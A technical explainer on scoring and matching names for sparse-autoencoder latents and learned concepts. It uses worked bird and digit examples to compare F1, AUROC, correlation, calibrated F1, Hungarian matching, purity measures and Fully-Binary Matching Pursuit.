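Precision cannot show that a name is too broad, because adding positive labels never lowers it. A latent that fires on 80 per cent of striped birds will also fire on about 80 per cent of any random half of them, so recall cannot show that a name is too narrow. F1 passes because it combines precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues found that harmonic means of other pairs of metrics with opposite weaknesses usually pass too.

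F1, IoU, correlation and cosine similarity (correlation without first subtracting the averages) pass every version of the tests. The version of AUPRC on the paper's list of passing measures takes the unit's firings as the truth. The version defined here passed on average for real units and failed only for simulated units with a base rate near one half. At that base rate, doubling the labels marks nearly every example as having the concept, so any ranking has high precision. This failure should seldom matter for SAE latents, which usually fire rarely.

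Accuracy and AUROC fail on rare concepts. For a latent that matches its concept perfectly, removing half the labels lowers accuracy by $\pi/2$ and AUROC by $\pi/(2(2-\pi))$. At a base rate of 1 per cent, they fall by 0.005 and 0.0025. At 0.1 per cent, both fall by less than the required 0.001. F1 falls by a third and IoU by a half at any base rate. The results on real units fit this. AUROC passed for every concept neuron in a bottleneck model trained on CUB, where Oikarinen and colleagues used only concepts present in at least 5 per cent of the images. It fell for only about 21 per cent of the output neurons of an image classifier whose classes each covered 0.1 per cent of the images.

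This contradicts McDermott and colleagues less than it seems to, because AUROC fails partly by moving too little rather than by moving the wrong way. When Oikarinen and colleagues lowered the required fall from 0.001 to 0.0001, the figure for that classifier rose from about 21 to 78 per cent. AUROC can therefore still rank latents sensibly, but a score of 0.99 for a rare concept is weak evidence that the name is right, because a much worse name could score almost as high.

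The ranking test used units whose function is known, such as the output neuron for one class or one word. In ten settings, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pair of unit and concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs outranked the incorrect ones. Correlation did best, followed by cosine similarity. AUROC did better on average than AUPRC as defined here, which supports McDermott and colleagues.

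In one setting, precision scored 0.999 with 1,000 image classes as the candidate concepts, but only 0.083 after Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories and units for them. A neuron for one breed of dog also has perfect precision for "dog" and "animal", so precision gives no reason to prefer the breed's name. Correlation fell only to 0.94. AUPRC fell from nearly 1 to 0.11, probably because it tends to be higher for common concepts, so "animal" can outscore the breed.

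Cosine similarity can change when a constant is added to every activation, even though this doesn't change what a neuron responds to. Adding 1 to every activation of the bottleneck model's concept neurons reduced cosine similarity's ranking score from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the average. Correlation is therefore the best supported choice for activations, and F1 is a reasonable one for firings, although most of the evidence comes from output neurons and none from SAE latents. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on the ranking, since hidden units may differ from output neurons.

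Researchers often use weaker measures because they take less work. In the bird example, estimating precision means checking 150 photographs, while estimating recall also requires finding the striped birds among the other 9,850. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most of the human studies they reviewed measured only precision or something close to it, and they knew of none that used a measure that passes both tests.

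Generating examples makes recall easier to estimate, but it creates missing labels. A researcher who generates pictures of striped bellies and counts every ordinary photograph as a negative mislabels every ordinary photograph that shows a striped belly. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating recall from generated examples and precision from human judgments of real ones, then combining the two into an F1 score.

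### Where to set the threshold

Filling in the matrix requires a rule for what counts as firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count any activation above zero. This is natural for an SAE, whose encoder sets most activations to exactly zero, but the effective cutoff can differ between latents. In Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, the encoder replaces any value below a latent's own learned threshold with zero.

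Ordinary neurons rarely have an activation of zero, so Oikarinen and colleagues count only the highest activations, a fixed share of the total, as firings. That share limits the possible score. If the top 0.5 per cent of 10,000 photographs count, the latent fires 50 times and can detect at most half of the 100 striped birds. If the top 5 per cent count, it fires 500 times and its precision cannot exceed 0.2.

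A latent has a separate activation on every token, so long texts also require a choice of how to combine these activations. Jørgensen and Hansen compute the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fires and count the post as a positive if that share exceeds a threshold. They try 19 thresholds, from 5 to 95 per cent, and keep the one with the best score for each pair of latent and tag.

Raising a threshold normally increases precision and reduces recall. If most of the 70 false firings on birds are weak, a higher threshold might leave 75 correct firings and 15 false ones, and F1 would rise from 0.64 to 0.79. The improvement is real only if it holds on other photographs. Choosing the best of 19 thresholds on the same examples used to compute F1 will inflate it somewhat, and more so when there are few positives.

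Any threshold also discards information about how strongly the latent activates. Oikarinen and colleagues think correlation outranked F1 partly for this reason and partly because it is hard to find one share that suits every unit. In the bird example, the same four counts were compatible with an AUPRC of 0.27 or 0.80, depending on the activation strengths.

Looking only at the top activations is like setting a very high threshold and ignoring recall. The 20 strongest firings of the bird latent could all be correct even though nearly half of its 150 firings are wrong. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* measured how often a judge could pick out the one text that did not activate a latent. Accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher when the other texts came from the strongest tenth of the latent's firings than when they came from the weakest tenth. It also found that the most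 interpretable latents scored above 0.75 even for weak firings, so weak firings are not just noise that a researcher can leave out.

Adding some random examples to the top ones does not solve the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation on 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent of activations and 25 random inputs. In the extra-labels test, the score fell for only 60.3 per cent of units, down from 99.9 per cent. Such a sample contains too many strong firings, which makes correlation behave more like precision. Researchers can still sample strong firings heavily to save labelling if they weight the results to undo the imbalance.

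### Calibrated F1

F1 depends on the base rate, which makes it awkward to compare a latent's fit to a common tag with its fit to a rare one. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) solves this by computing the score as if every concept had the same base rate, a reference rate $\pi_0$ that the researcher chooses.

At the true base rate $\pi$, there are $(1-\pi)/\pi$ negatives for every positive. At the reference rate there would be $(1-\pi_0)/\pi_0$. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, the number of false positives per true positive changes by the ratio of the second quantity to the first:

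$$w = \frac{\pi\,(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The calibrated F1 that Jørgensen and Hansen use multiplies the false positives by this weight:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN} = \frac{2h}{1+h+\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,f}.$$

The true base rate no longer appears on the right-hand side. For the bird latent, a reference rate of one half gives $w \approx 0.01$ and a score of 0.89, the same as for the balanced set of photographs. A reference rate of 1 per cent gives $w = 1$ and the ordinary F1 of 0.64. A reference rate of 0.1 per cent gives $w \approx 10$ and a score of 0.18.

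Jørgensen and Hansen chose a reference rate of 0.1 per cent, although they expect many apparent false positives to be posts that mention a topic without carrying its tag, and a low rate makes each of these count for more. They explain that when false positives count heavily, the best threshold is a high one. A high threshold leaves out posts that mention Europe once and keeps those that discuss it throughout, which users are more likely to have tagged correctly.

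They illustrate this with a simulation in which a latent's activity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when the concept is absent and on 2 when it is present. A threshold of 1 catches 84 per cent of the positives and has a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent. A threshold of 3 catches only 16 per cent of the positives but has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. At a reference rate of one half, the low threshold has a calibrated score of 0.84 and the high one 0.27. At a reference rate of 0.1 per cent, the high threshold scores better, at about 0.13 compared with about 0.01 for the low one.

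The drawback is that the score can favour a latent that misses most of the concept. The reference rate determines how much each kind of error counts, so Siblini and colleagues advise keeping it close to the true rate unless there is a reason not to. On four datasets with very rare positives, calibrating to one half produced model rankings closer to AUROC's than to those of the original measures. Jørgensen and Hansen's reference rate changes nothing for a tag on one post in a thousand, but it makes a false positive count about ten times as much for a tag on one post in a hundred.

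It is unclear how much the calibration contributed to their results. They tuned the reference rate by hand, judging the labels by how well they worked for steering. Ordinary F1 did poorly at first but well in a later run. They suspect this was because they had meanwhile raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50.

Calibration removes the effect of the base rate on the expected score, but the score is still unreliable when there are few positives. With five tagged posts, recall can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, Jørgensen and Hansen found that the calibrated score varied widely when there were few positives. Below about 40 positives, the scores formed visible bands because so few combinations of hits and misses were possible. For a latent with a true recall of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.18 with five positives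 and 0.06 with fifty. Fifty positives are enough to reject a poor label, but not to choose between two latents with recalls of 0.78 and 0.82. The minimum may also help because an SAE is more likely to have learned a latent for a popular topic.

### Reading the errors

To decide what to do about a poor label, the researcher has to look at the false positives and the misses separately, because F1 combines them into one score. Some of each will be annotation errors, and the rest usually indicate a problem with the label or the latent.

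False positives suggest that the latent has a second meaning or that its name is too narrow. If 60 of the bird latent's 70 false positives show wooden fences, the latent probably responds to two unrelated things. One possible cause is hedging, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as the merging of correlated components into one latent when an SAE has fewer latents than features to represent. If the 60 photographs instead show birds with streaked bellies, "striped or streaked belly" might be a better name.

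The researcher has to recount under the new name, because it changes the number of positives as well as the number of false positives. Precision rises to 140 out of 150, or 0.93, however many streaked birds are in the data. If only 70 birds have streaked bellies, there are 170 positives, recall is 0.82 and F1 rises from 0.64 to 0.88. If 300 birds have them, recall falls to 0.35 and F1 to 0.51, so the broader name is worse than the original. In that case the latent activates on only some streaked birds, and the researcher still has to find out which ones.

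Misses have more possible causes. The name may be too broad, for example if the latent fired only on striped sparrows. The missed birds would then have an obvious property in common, and a narrower name would fix the problem. But sometimes no name would fix it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using names. They gave a language model 15 text snippets that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the latent.

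Tian and colleagues applied this to an SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To rule out badly written texts as the cause, they showed people 62 texts that had failed to activate the intended latent. People rated 79 per cent of these as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it. The 6 per cent rate may not hold for all latents, because the researchers had excluded most of the sample by removing rare latents and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

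Splitting and absorption both produce gaps of this kind, and looking at which other latents fire on the missed examples helps to tell them apart. If one other latent fires on most of the misses, the concept has probably split. Chanin and colleagues test for this by adding latents one at a time to a small classifier and checking whether F1 rises by more than 0.03. Adding the second latent clearly raised F1 for L, which has separate latents for capital and lowercase, but left it about the same for N.

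In absorption, a latent fails to fire on seemingly arbitrary tokens, each of which tends to have its own specific latent. The "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81, which most researchers would accept as a good match, but the score doesn't show that the latent misses "short". Chanin and colleagues look for such cases among tokens that a linear probe classifies correctly but on which no latent for the letter fires. They then check whether a single other latent points slightly in the probe's direction and, when set to zero, affects the model's spelling far more than any other latent does. They consider their count an underestimate because it excludes cases in which several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent still fires weakly.

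A latent can also miss many examples of its concept because the SAE allows so few latents to fire at once, as with the planted features of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in first-letter latents. If most latents in an SAE have high precision but low recall, trying an SAE with a different sparsity may help more than renaming each latent.

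## Matching many latents to many concepts

A latent that agrees fairly well with "striped belly" may agree just as well with "striped wings", and nobody will notice if "striped belly" is the only concept checked. Suppose the 10,000 bird photographs also have labels for striped wings and orange plumage, and there are three latents, of which A is the "striped belly" latent from before. Extending the confusion matrix gives one row per concept and one column per latent. Each cell counts the photographs that have the concept and on which the latent fires:

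| | Latent A (150 firings) | Latent B (60 firings) | Latent C (80 firings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly (100 birds) | 80 | 48 | 9 |
| Striped wings (150 birds) | 90 | 21 | 23 |
| Orange plumage (120 birds) | 27 | 9 | 60 |

For each photograph, the researcher adds 1 to every cell whose concept is present and whose latent fires. If a bird has both kinds of stripes and A and B both fire, the photograph adds to four cells, so the cells in a row may not add up to the number of birds with that concept. They do add up when the concepts exclude one another and the model picks exactly one per example, as when it classifies handwritten digits.

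Dividing each row by the number of birds with the concept gives recall. Dividing each column by the latent's number of firings gives precision:

| Recall / precision | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.80 | 0.09 / 0.11 |
| Striped wings | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.14 / 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.29 |
| Orange plumage | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.50 / 0.75 |

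The two ways of dividing suggest different names for A. Striped bellies are the best match by recall, since A fires on 80 per cent of them and on only 60 per cent of striped wings. But A fits striped wings best by precision, since more of its firings are on striped wings than on striped bellies. A matrix normalised in only one direction would show only one of these matches.

A column with two high values, like A's, can mean that the latent responds to both concepts or that the concepts tend to occur together. Testing the latent on birds with stripes in only one of the two places can distinguish these cases. A row with no high value means that no single latent tracks the concept well.

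### Assigning latents to concepts

Assigning names requires a single score for each cell. F1 will do, and so would correlation:

| F1 | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Striped wings | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Orange plumage | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The simplest rule is to match each concept to its best latent, as Karvonen and colleagues did for chess. Here, that matches both striped bellies and striped wings to A, matches orange plumage to C, and leaves B unlabeled.

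Greedy matching allows each latent only one concept. It matches the pair with the highest score in the table, crosses out that pair's row and column, and repeats. It matches A to striped bellies (0.64) and C to orange plumage (0.60), which leaves B for striped wings with a score of only 0.20, for a total of 1.44.

The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the one-to-one assignment with the greatest total. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of concept $i$ with latent $j$, and $B_{ij}$ is 1 when the two are paired and 0 otherwise, it solves

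$$\max_{B}\ \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,B_{ij},$$

with at most one 1 in every row and column of $B$ and as many pairs as the table allows. Here it gives B to striped bellies, A to striped wings and C to orange plumage, for a total of 1.80. It gives up 0.04 on striped bellies to gain 0.40 on striped wings.

With three concepts and three latents there are only six assignments to compare, but with 500 of each their number has more than 1,100 digits. The algorithm avoids listing them. It first turns scores into costs by subtracting each from the highest score, 0.64. It then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from that row, and the smallest remaining cost in each column from that column. This changes every complete assignment's total by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. In the bird example, the result is:

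| Remaining cost | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Striped wings | 0 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Orange plumage | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0 |

No cost is negative, so an assignment that uses only zeros has the lowest possible total cost. Striped wings has a zero only under A, so it gets A, which leaves B for striped bellies. If no complete assignment uses only zeros, the algorithm adjusts the costs to create new zeros and tries again.

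If every concept has a different best latent, all three rules agree, apart from ties. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) uses this fact in a method that first estimates each concept's best match separately. Estimation errors can assign two concepts to the same latent, so the method then solves a matching problem, which changes nothing if the separate choices were already one-to-one.

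The best rule depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to find striped bellies should use A, regardless of how the other concepts are matched, but the Hungarian algorithm is better for giving each concept a different latent. Labeling A "striped wings" would still mislead readers who don't also see its higher score for striped bellies, so any report of the assignment should include the competing scores.

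A one-to-one assignment can also produce names with little support. In *SCoCCA*, Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026) use the Hungarian algorithm to name directions in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They average the representations of the images in each class, such as "beagle", and measure the cosine similarity between each average and each learned direction. The algorithm pairs directions with classes to maximize total similarity. Every direction gets a class name, even if it resembles no class closely. The scores are also computed from class averages rather than from each direction's firings, so they do not show how often a name would be right on individual images.

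### Permuted and collapsed concepts

The matrix can show which wrong names are easy to repair and which are impossible to repair. The clearest examples come from neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts named concepts from the input and a logical rule computes the answer from them. Researchers usually train these models on the answers alone because concept labels are expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a failure called a reasoning shortcut, in which the model gets the answers right with the wrong concepts.

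Their example is a model that reads two handwritten digits separately and adds them. Its training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The model could learn to read the digits correctly. But it could also read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. It would then compute 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, and both answers would be right. With 100 images of each digit, the confusion matrix would be:

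| True digit | Read as 1 | Read as 3 | Read as 4 | Read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Every name is wrong, but each row and each column has exactly one filled cell, so the concepts are only permuted and renaming the columns fixes them. Without the renaming, the model would label a 4 and a 3 as 3 and 1 and add them to get 4 instead of 7.

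Another shortcut reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4. It also gets both training sums right, as 5 + 4 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5:

| True digit | Read as 1 | Read as 4 | Read as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Here 2 and 5 have collapsed into one reading. The Hungarian algorithm would match that reading to one of them, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and leave the other unmatched. "2 or 5" would be an accurate name, but under any name the model gives the same answer to 2 + 3 as to 5 + 3, because it cannot distinguish the two digits.

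More varied training data can rule out both shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues add two sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. The first forces the model to read 5 correctly, the second then fixes 3, and the original sums fix 4 and 2. They also suggest training the model to give the product of the digits as well as the sum. Every reading that fits the two original examples is then a permutation of the digits, so renaming would repair it. They state that only the correct reading fits, but a model that swaps 4 and 5 gets the same sum and product.

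For some rules, no amount of such data would help. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that swaps these two concepts makes the right decision in every scene. The error matters once someone reuses the concepts with another rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If its model swapped the concepts, it would drive on with pedestrians on the road.

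In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take such shortcuts in practice. They trained several models on pairs of handwritten digits without concept labels. Before scoring the concepts, they renamed them with the Hungarian algorithm, matching the learned concepts to the true ones by correlation. One model, Deep Symbolic Learning, also had to learn the rule that combines the digits. When the task was to add the digits, it reached an F1 of 0.96 for the answers and 0.98 for the digits. When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd or even, it still reached 0.94 for the answers, but its F1 for the digits was 0.07.

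A model that distinguishes only odd digits from even ones can answer the second task perfectly, and such a collapse would produce the score of 0.07. It would use two readings, each covering five digits. The best renaming gives each reading to one digit, with precision 0.2, recall 1 and F1 0.33. The other eight digits score zero, so the average over ten digits is 0.07. Bortolotti and colleagues chose the renaming on the same test data they used for scoring, which can only have raised the scores.

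They also measured collapse directly. If there are $m$ possible true values and the model ever predicts $p$ of them, then

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}.$$

Using two readings out of ten gives 0.80, the value they found for Deep Symbolic Learning on the odd-or-even task. The measure can miss errors, because it is zero for any permutation and counts a reading as used after a single stray prediction. On the same task, a model called SENN had a collapse of only 0.01 but still confused the digits, with an F1 of 0.49 even after the best renaming.

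Giving a model the correct rule did not solve the problem. DeepProbLog, which had the rule from the start, scored 0.99 for the answers but only 0.43 for the digits. Contrastive learning trains a model to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones. Of the usual remedies that need no concept labels, it was the only one that clearly reduced collapse, but it did not make the concepts more accurate. A model can therefore learn distinct concepts that do not match the true digits.

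### When relabelling works

Relabelling works when the learned concepts equal the true ones up to their order and a reversible change of each one. If $g_1, \dots, g_k$ are the true concepts and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ the learned ones, Bortolotti and colleagues require that

$$c_i = \psi_i\big(g_{\pi(i)}\big) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\pi$ changes only the order and each $\psi_i$ is reversible. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" changes only the order. Reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 is a reversible change of a single concept, the digit's value. So is a variable that is high for plain bellies and low for striped ones. Reading both 2 and 5 as 4 is not reversible, because nobody can work back from the reading to the digit. A variable that mixes striped bellies with striped wings fails for a different reason: it depends on two true concepts instead of one.

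Identifiability is the question of whether training must lead to concepts that meet this condition. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that it must if the task allows no shortcut in which each combination of true concepts always produces the same learned combination. They assume that the input determines the true concepts, that these determine the answer, and that the model fits the answers perfectly. They also restrict how the model may combine uncertain concepts. These assumptions are demanding, and Marconato and colleagues think that a model trained without concept labels is unlikely to meet the condition by chance.

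Differences between classes of examples can also make concepts identifiable. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, give the example of sharks, which have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles, which have "shell" and "ocean". Under their assumptions, comparing the two classes separates "shell" from all the shark concepts, and "predator" and "sleek body" from all the turtle concepts. It need not separate "predator" from "sleek body", since sharks have both and turtles have neither. That would take more classes with suitable differences. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with enough such differences, all the concepts that vary between classes are identifiable up to order and a separate transformation of each. If only some concepts differ enough, the guarantee covers only those.

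Neither theorem shows that an ordinary SAE meets the condition, so a researcher has to check it against labelled examples for each set of latents. Even if the condition holds, too few labels can lead to the wrong match. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* shows that its method finds the right match with high probability given enough labelled examples, and that the task is easier when a latent's true link to its concept is stronger.

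### Latents that carry information about other concepts

A latent can predict its own concept perfectly and still carry information about other concepts. This is called impurity, and a table of firings can miss it completely. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, built an extreme case with five concepts and one variable for each. A variable was between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. They divided each range into 16 narrow bands, one for each combination of the other four concepts. A threshold of 0.5 gives every variable an F1 of 1 for its own concept, but the exact value of any one variable is enough to determine all five concepts.

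To detect this, they compute a purity matrix. For each latent $i$ and concept $j$, they train a small neural network to predict concept $j$ from latent $i$ alone and record its AUROC on test data. The latents must already be matched to concepts, so that the diagonal shows how well each latent predicts its own concept. The off-diagonal entries show how well each latent predicts the other concepts.

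High values off the diagonal do not always mean impurity. If birds with striped bellies often have striped wings, even a perfect "striped belly" latent will help to predict striped wings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore compute a second matrix in the same way from the true concept labels and use it as the reference. The oracle impurity score measures the difference between the two:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\pi_{ij}^{\text{latents}}-\pi_{ij}^{\text{truth}}\right)^2}.$$

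Here $k$ is the number of concepts and $\pi_{ij}$ is an entry of a purity matrix. The factor $2/k$ keeps the score between 0 and 1, because no entry should differ from its reference by more than one half.

Suppose the true concepts "striped belly" and "striped wings" each predict the other with an AUROC of 0.70. The "belly" latent predicts striped bellies with 0.95 and striped wings with 0.90. The "wings" latent predicts striped wings with 0.95 and striped bellies with 0.70. The differences from the reference are −0.05, 0.20, 0 and −0.05, which gives a score of 0.21. The main problem is that the belly latent predicts striped wings too well. A researcher who assumed the concepts were unrelated would use 0.50 as the reference instead of 0.70. The score would then be 0.45, and the wings latent would wrongly look impure too.

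In the five-concept experiment, the latents with the hidden bands had an impurity score of 22.6 per cent, while those without them scored 4.7 per cent. Three older measures, designed to test whether a model's latents capture separate factors, showed no significant difference between the two sets, and a fourth differed by about half a percentage point. The impurity score also understated the problem. The true concepts were only weakly related, so a network that read the bands perfectly would have produced a score of about 75 per cent. A low score can therefore mean either that the latents are pure or that the networks failed to find the extra information.

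The score also ignores the sign of each difference, so it rises when a latent carries too little information as well as when it carries too much. A single bad entry in a large matrix can also have little effect on the score. With 100 concepts, a latent that fully reveals one unrelated concept adds only 0.01 to the score if everything else is perfect. A researcher who plans to use a particular latent should look at its row in the matrix as well as the overall score.

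Impurity matters most when people correct a model's concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two concept bottleneck models with similar concept and task accuracy. One had to express each concept as a number between 0 and 1, while the other could use any number and had a much higher impurity score. When the researchers corrected randomly chosen concepts, the purer model's task accuracy rose and the other's fell. As with leakage, the second stage of the less pure model may have relied on extra information in the concept values, which a correction overwrites.

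### Latents and concepts left over

Some latents and concepts will have no good match, and an average score can hide both. Suppose 80 of 100 concepts have a latent with an F1 of 0.90 and the other 20 have none that scores above zero. The average over all concepts is 0.72, the same as if the best latent for every concept scored 0.72. The average over the matched concepts is 0.90, which leaves out the 20 failures. Neither average covers the unmatched latents. In an SAE with 6,144 latents, like that of Kerrigan and colleagues, a one-to-one matching with 100 concepts leaves at least 6,044 latents unmatched.

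In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the ideal as a one-to-one correspondence between latents and concepts. They list four ways to fall short of it: a concept may have several redundant latents or none, and a latent may mix several concepts or never fire. If an SAE has fewer latents than concepts, some concepts must share a latent or go without one, while any latents beyond the number of concepts must be redundant or unused. These limits apply to the full set of concepts in the model, which is usually much larger than the researcher's list.

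Zhang and Wang also object to averages that count every latent equally, because a few latents supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In the SAEs they examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input, and more than 30 per cent in some SAEs. The latents that contributed most also tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant. If the ten most frequently firing latents in an SAE of 4,000 had no match, the share of matched latents would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point. Reporting the share of activation that comes from matched latents would show how much activation the matches leave out.

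The matching should allow concepts to go unmatched. Otherwise the Hungarian algorithm will pair a concept with a latent that scores 0.02 if no better one is available. A simple solution is to choose a minimum score in advance and add one "no match" column per concept, with that score in every cell. The algorithm then leaves a concept unmatched whenever doing so gives a higher total score.

When a concept has no match, its row of scores can suggest why. If its highest-scoring latent is already matched to another concept, the two concepts may have collapsed into one latent, or the latent may respond to something they share. If every score is low, a linear probe can show whether the model's activations contain the concept. If the probe succeeds, the concept may have split across several latents.

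An unmatched latent should stay unnamed until a researcher has checked which examples it fires on. If it never fires on a large sample, the researcher can set it aside as dead. If it fires on nearly the same examples as a matched latent, it is probably redundant. Otherwise, the researcher can propose a new concept for it, label examples and add a row to the table.

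## Choosing several latents to stand for one concept

Splitting and absorption can leave a concept with no single latent that matches it well. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a simplified case with two latents, that common sparsity constraints favour splitting and absorption over a clean separation when the reconstruction is equally good. When no single latent matches well, a researcher can let a small group of latents stand for the concept and count the group as firing whenever any member fires (a logical OR).

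The obvious way to form a group is to take the few latents with the highest individual F1, but these often find the same examples. Suppose that images 1 to 8 show the concept and the others do not:

| Latents | Fires on | Correct | False | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.77 |
| B | 1–4, 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.62 |
| C | 6, 7 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.40 |
| A or B | 1–5, 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.71 |
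| A or C | 1–7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |

B is the second-best latent, but A already covers every image that B gets right. Adding B contributes only a false positive on image 9, so the pair scores worse than A alone. The best latent to add to A is C, even though C scores worst on its own.

### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

Klotz and colleagues choose groups with an algorithm they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP). Matching pursuit is an older method that approximates a signal by adding one component at a time. Their version uses only yes-or-no values: an image has the concept or lacks it, and a latent fires (has an activation above zero) or does not. For each concept, the algorithm starts with an empty group and treats every image that has the concept as uncovered. It then repeats four steps:

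1. Score every latent by how well its firings match the uncovered images, and pick the best one.
2. Mark the images on which this latent fires as covered.
3. Join its firings to the group's by OR.
4. Compute the group's F1 against the original labels. If F1 has not risen, drop the new latent and stop.

The search also ends when the group reaches a maximum size, which is three by default.

In the example, all eight images start out uncovered, so the first round picks A, the best single latent. This leaves images 6, 7 and 8. A and B fire on none of them and score zero. C fires on two of them and nowhere else, so it scores 0.80 and joins the group, whose F1 rises from 0.77 to 0.93. Only image 8 now remains, and no latent fires on it. Adding B would lower the group's F1 to 0.88, and adding A again would change nothing, so the search stops with A and C. (One formula in the paper joins the firings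 by AND, but the algorithm uses OR. Under AND, A and C would score zero because they never fire on the same image.)

The score in step 1 can be F1, but Klotz and colleagues recommend a variant that favours precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP+\beta^2\,FN+FP}, \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a miss counts a quarter as much as a false positive. This suits a group, because a later latent can fill in a miss but cannot undo a false positive. Suppose a fourth latent, D, fires on images 1 to 12, four of which lack the concept. Its F1 is 0.80, so a search that uses F1 picks D first, then stops because D already covers every image with the concept. With $\beta = 0.5$, D scores 0.71 and A scores 0.89, so the search picks A, then C, rejects D because it would lower F1, and ends with an F1 of 0.93. Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern on CUB's bird attributes.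 Searches that used F1 improved quickly at first but stalled early, while those with lower values of $\beta$ needed larger groups and tended to reach higher scores.

FBMP keeps every latent it picks, so it can miss the best group. Suppose latent P fires on images 2 to 7, Q on 1 to 4 and R on 5 to 8. FBMP picks P first and then needs both Q and R to cover images 1 and 8, although Q and R alone cover all eight. Checking every group would avoid this, but 4,096 latents form more than 11 billion groups of three.

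### Results on birds and everyday photographs

Klotz and colleagues tested FBMP on CUB and COCO, using SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents trained on the outputs of the image models CLIP and DINOv2. They compared four SAE designs. TopK keeps the 32 largest activations for each image. BatchTopK keeps the same number on average but lets it vary between images. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, in which smaller sets of latents must also reconstruct the activations. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. The main score is the average F1 over all concepts, minus the average F1 for an untrained SAE of the same size under the same procedure.

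FBMP with up to three latents per concept consistently beat matching each concept to its single best latent, for all four designs and on both datasets. When FBMP selects by F1, part of this advantage is guaranteed, because it starts from the same best latent and adds others only if F1 rises. But an untrained SAE also benefits from this, and the main score subtracts the untrained SAE's result. The advantage was largest for bird attributes with DINOv2, where single latents scored poorly at every dictionary size.

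The best dictionary size for birds depended on the design. With either image model, BatchTopK scored highest with 512 latents and Matryoshka with 256, while TopK improved up to 2,048. BatchTopK and Matryoshka may have declined in larger dictionaries because of overfitting, since both also became worse at reconstructing new bird images. JumpReLU's group score with CLIP rose steadily from 256 latents to 4,096, while its single-latent score slowly fell. Both trends would be expected if larger dictionaries split the attributes into more pieces.

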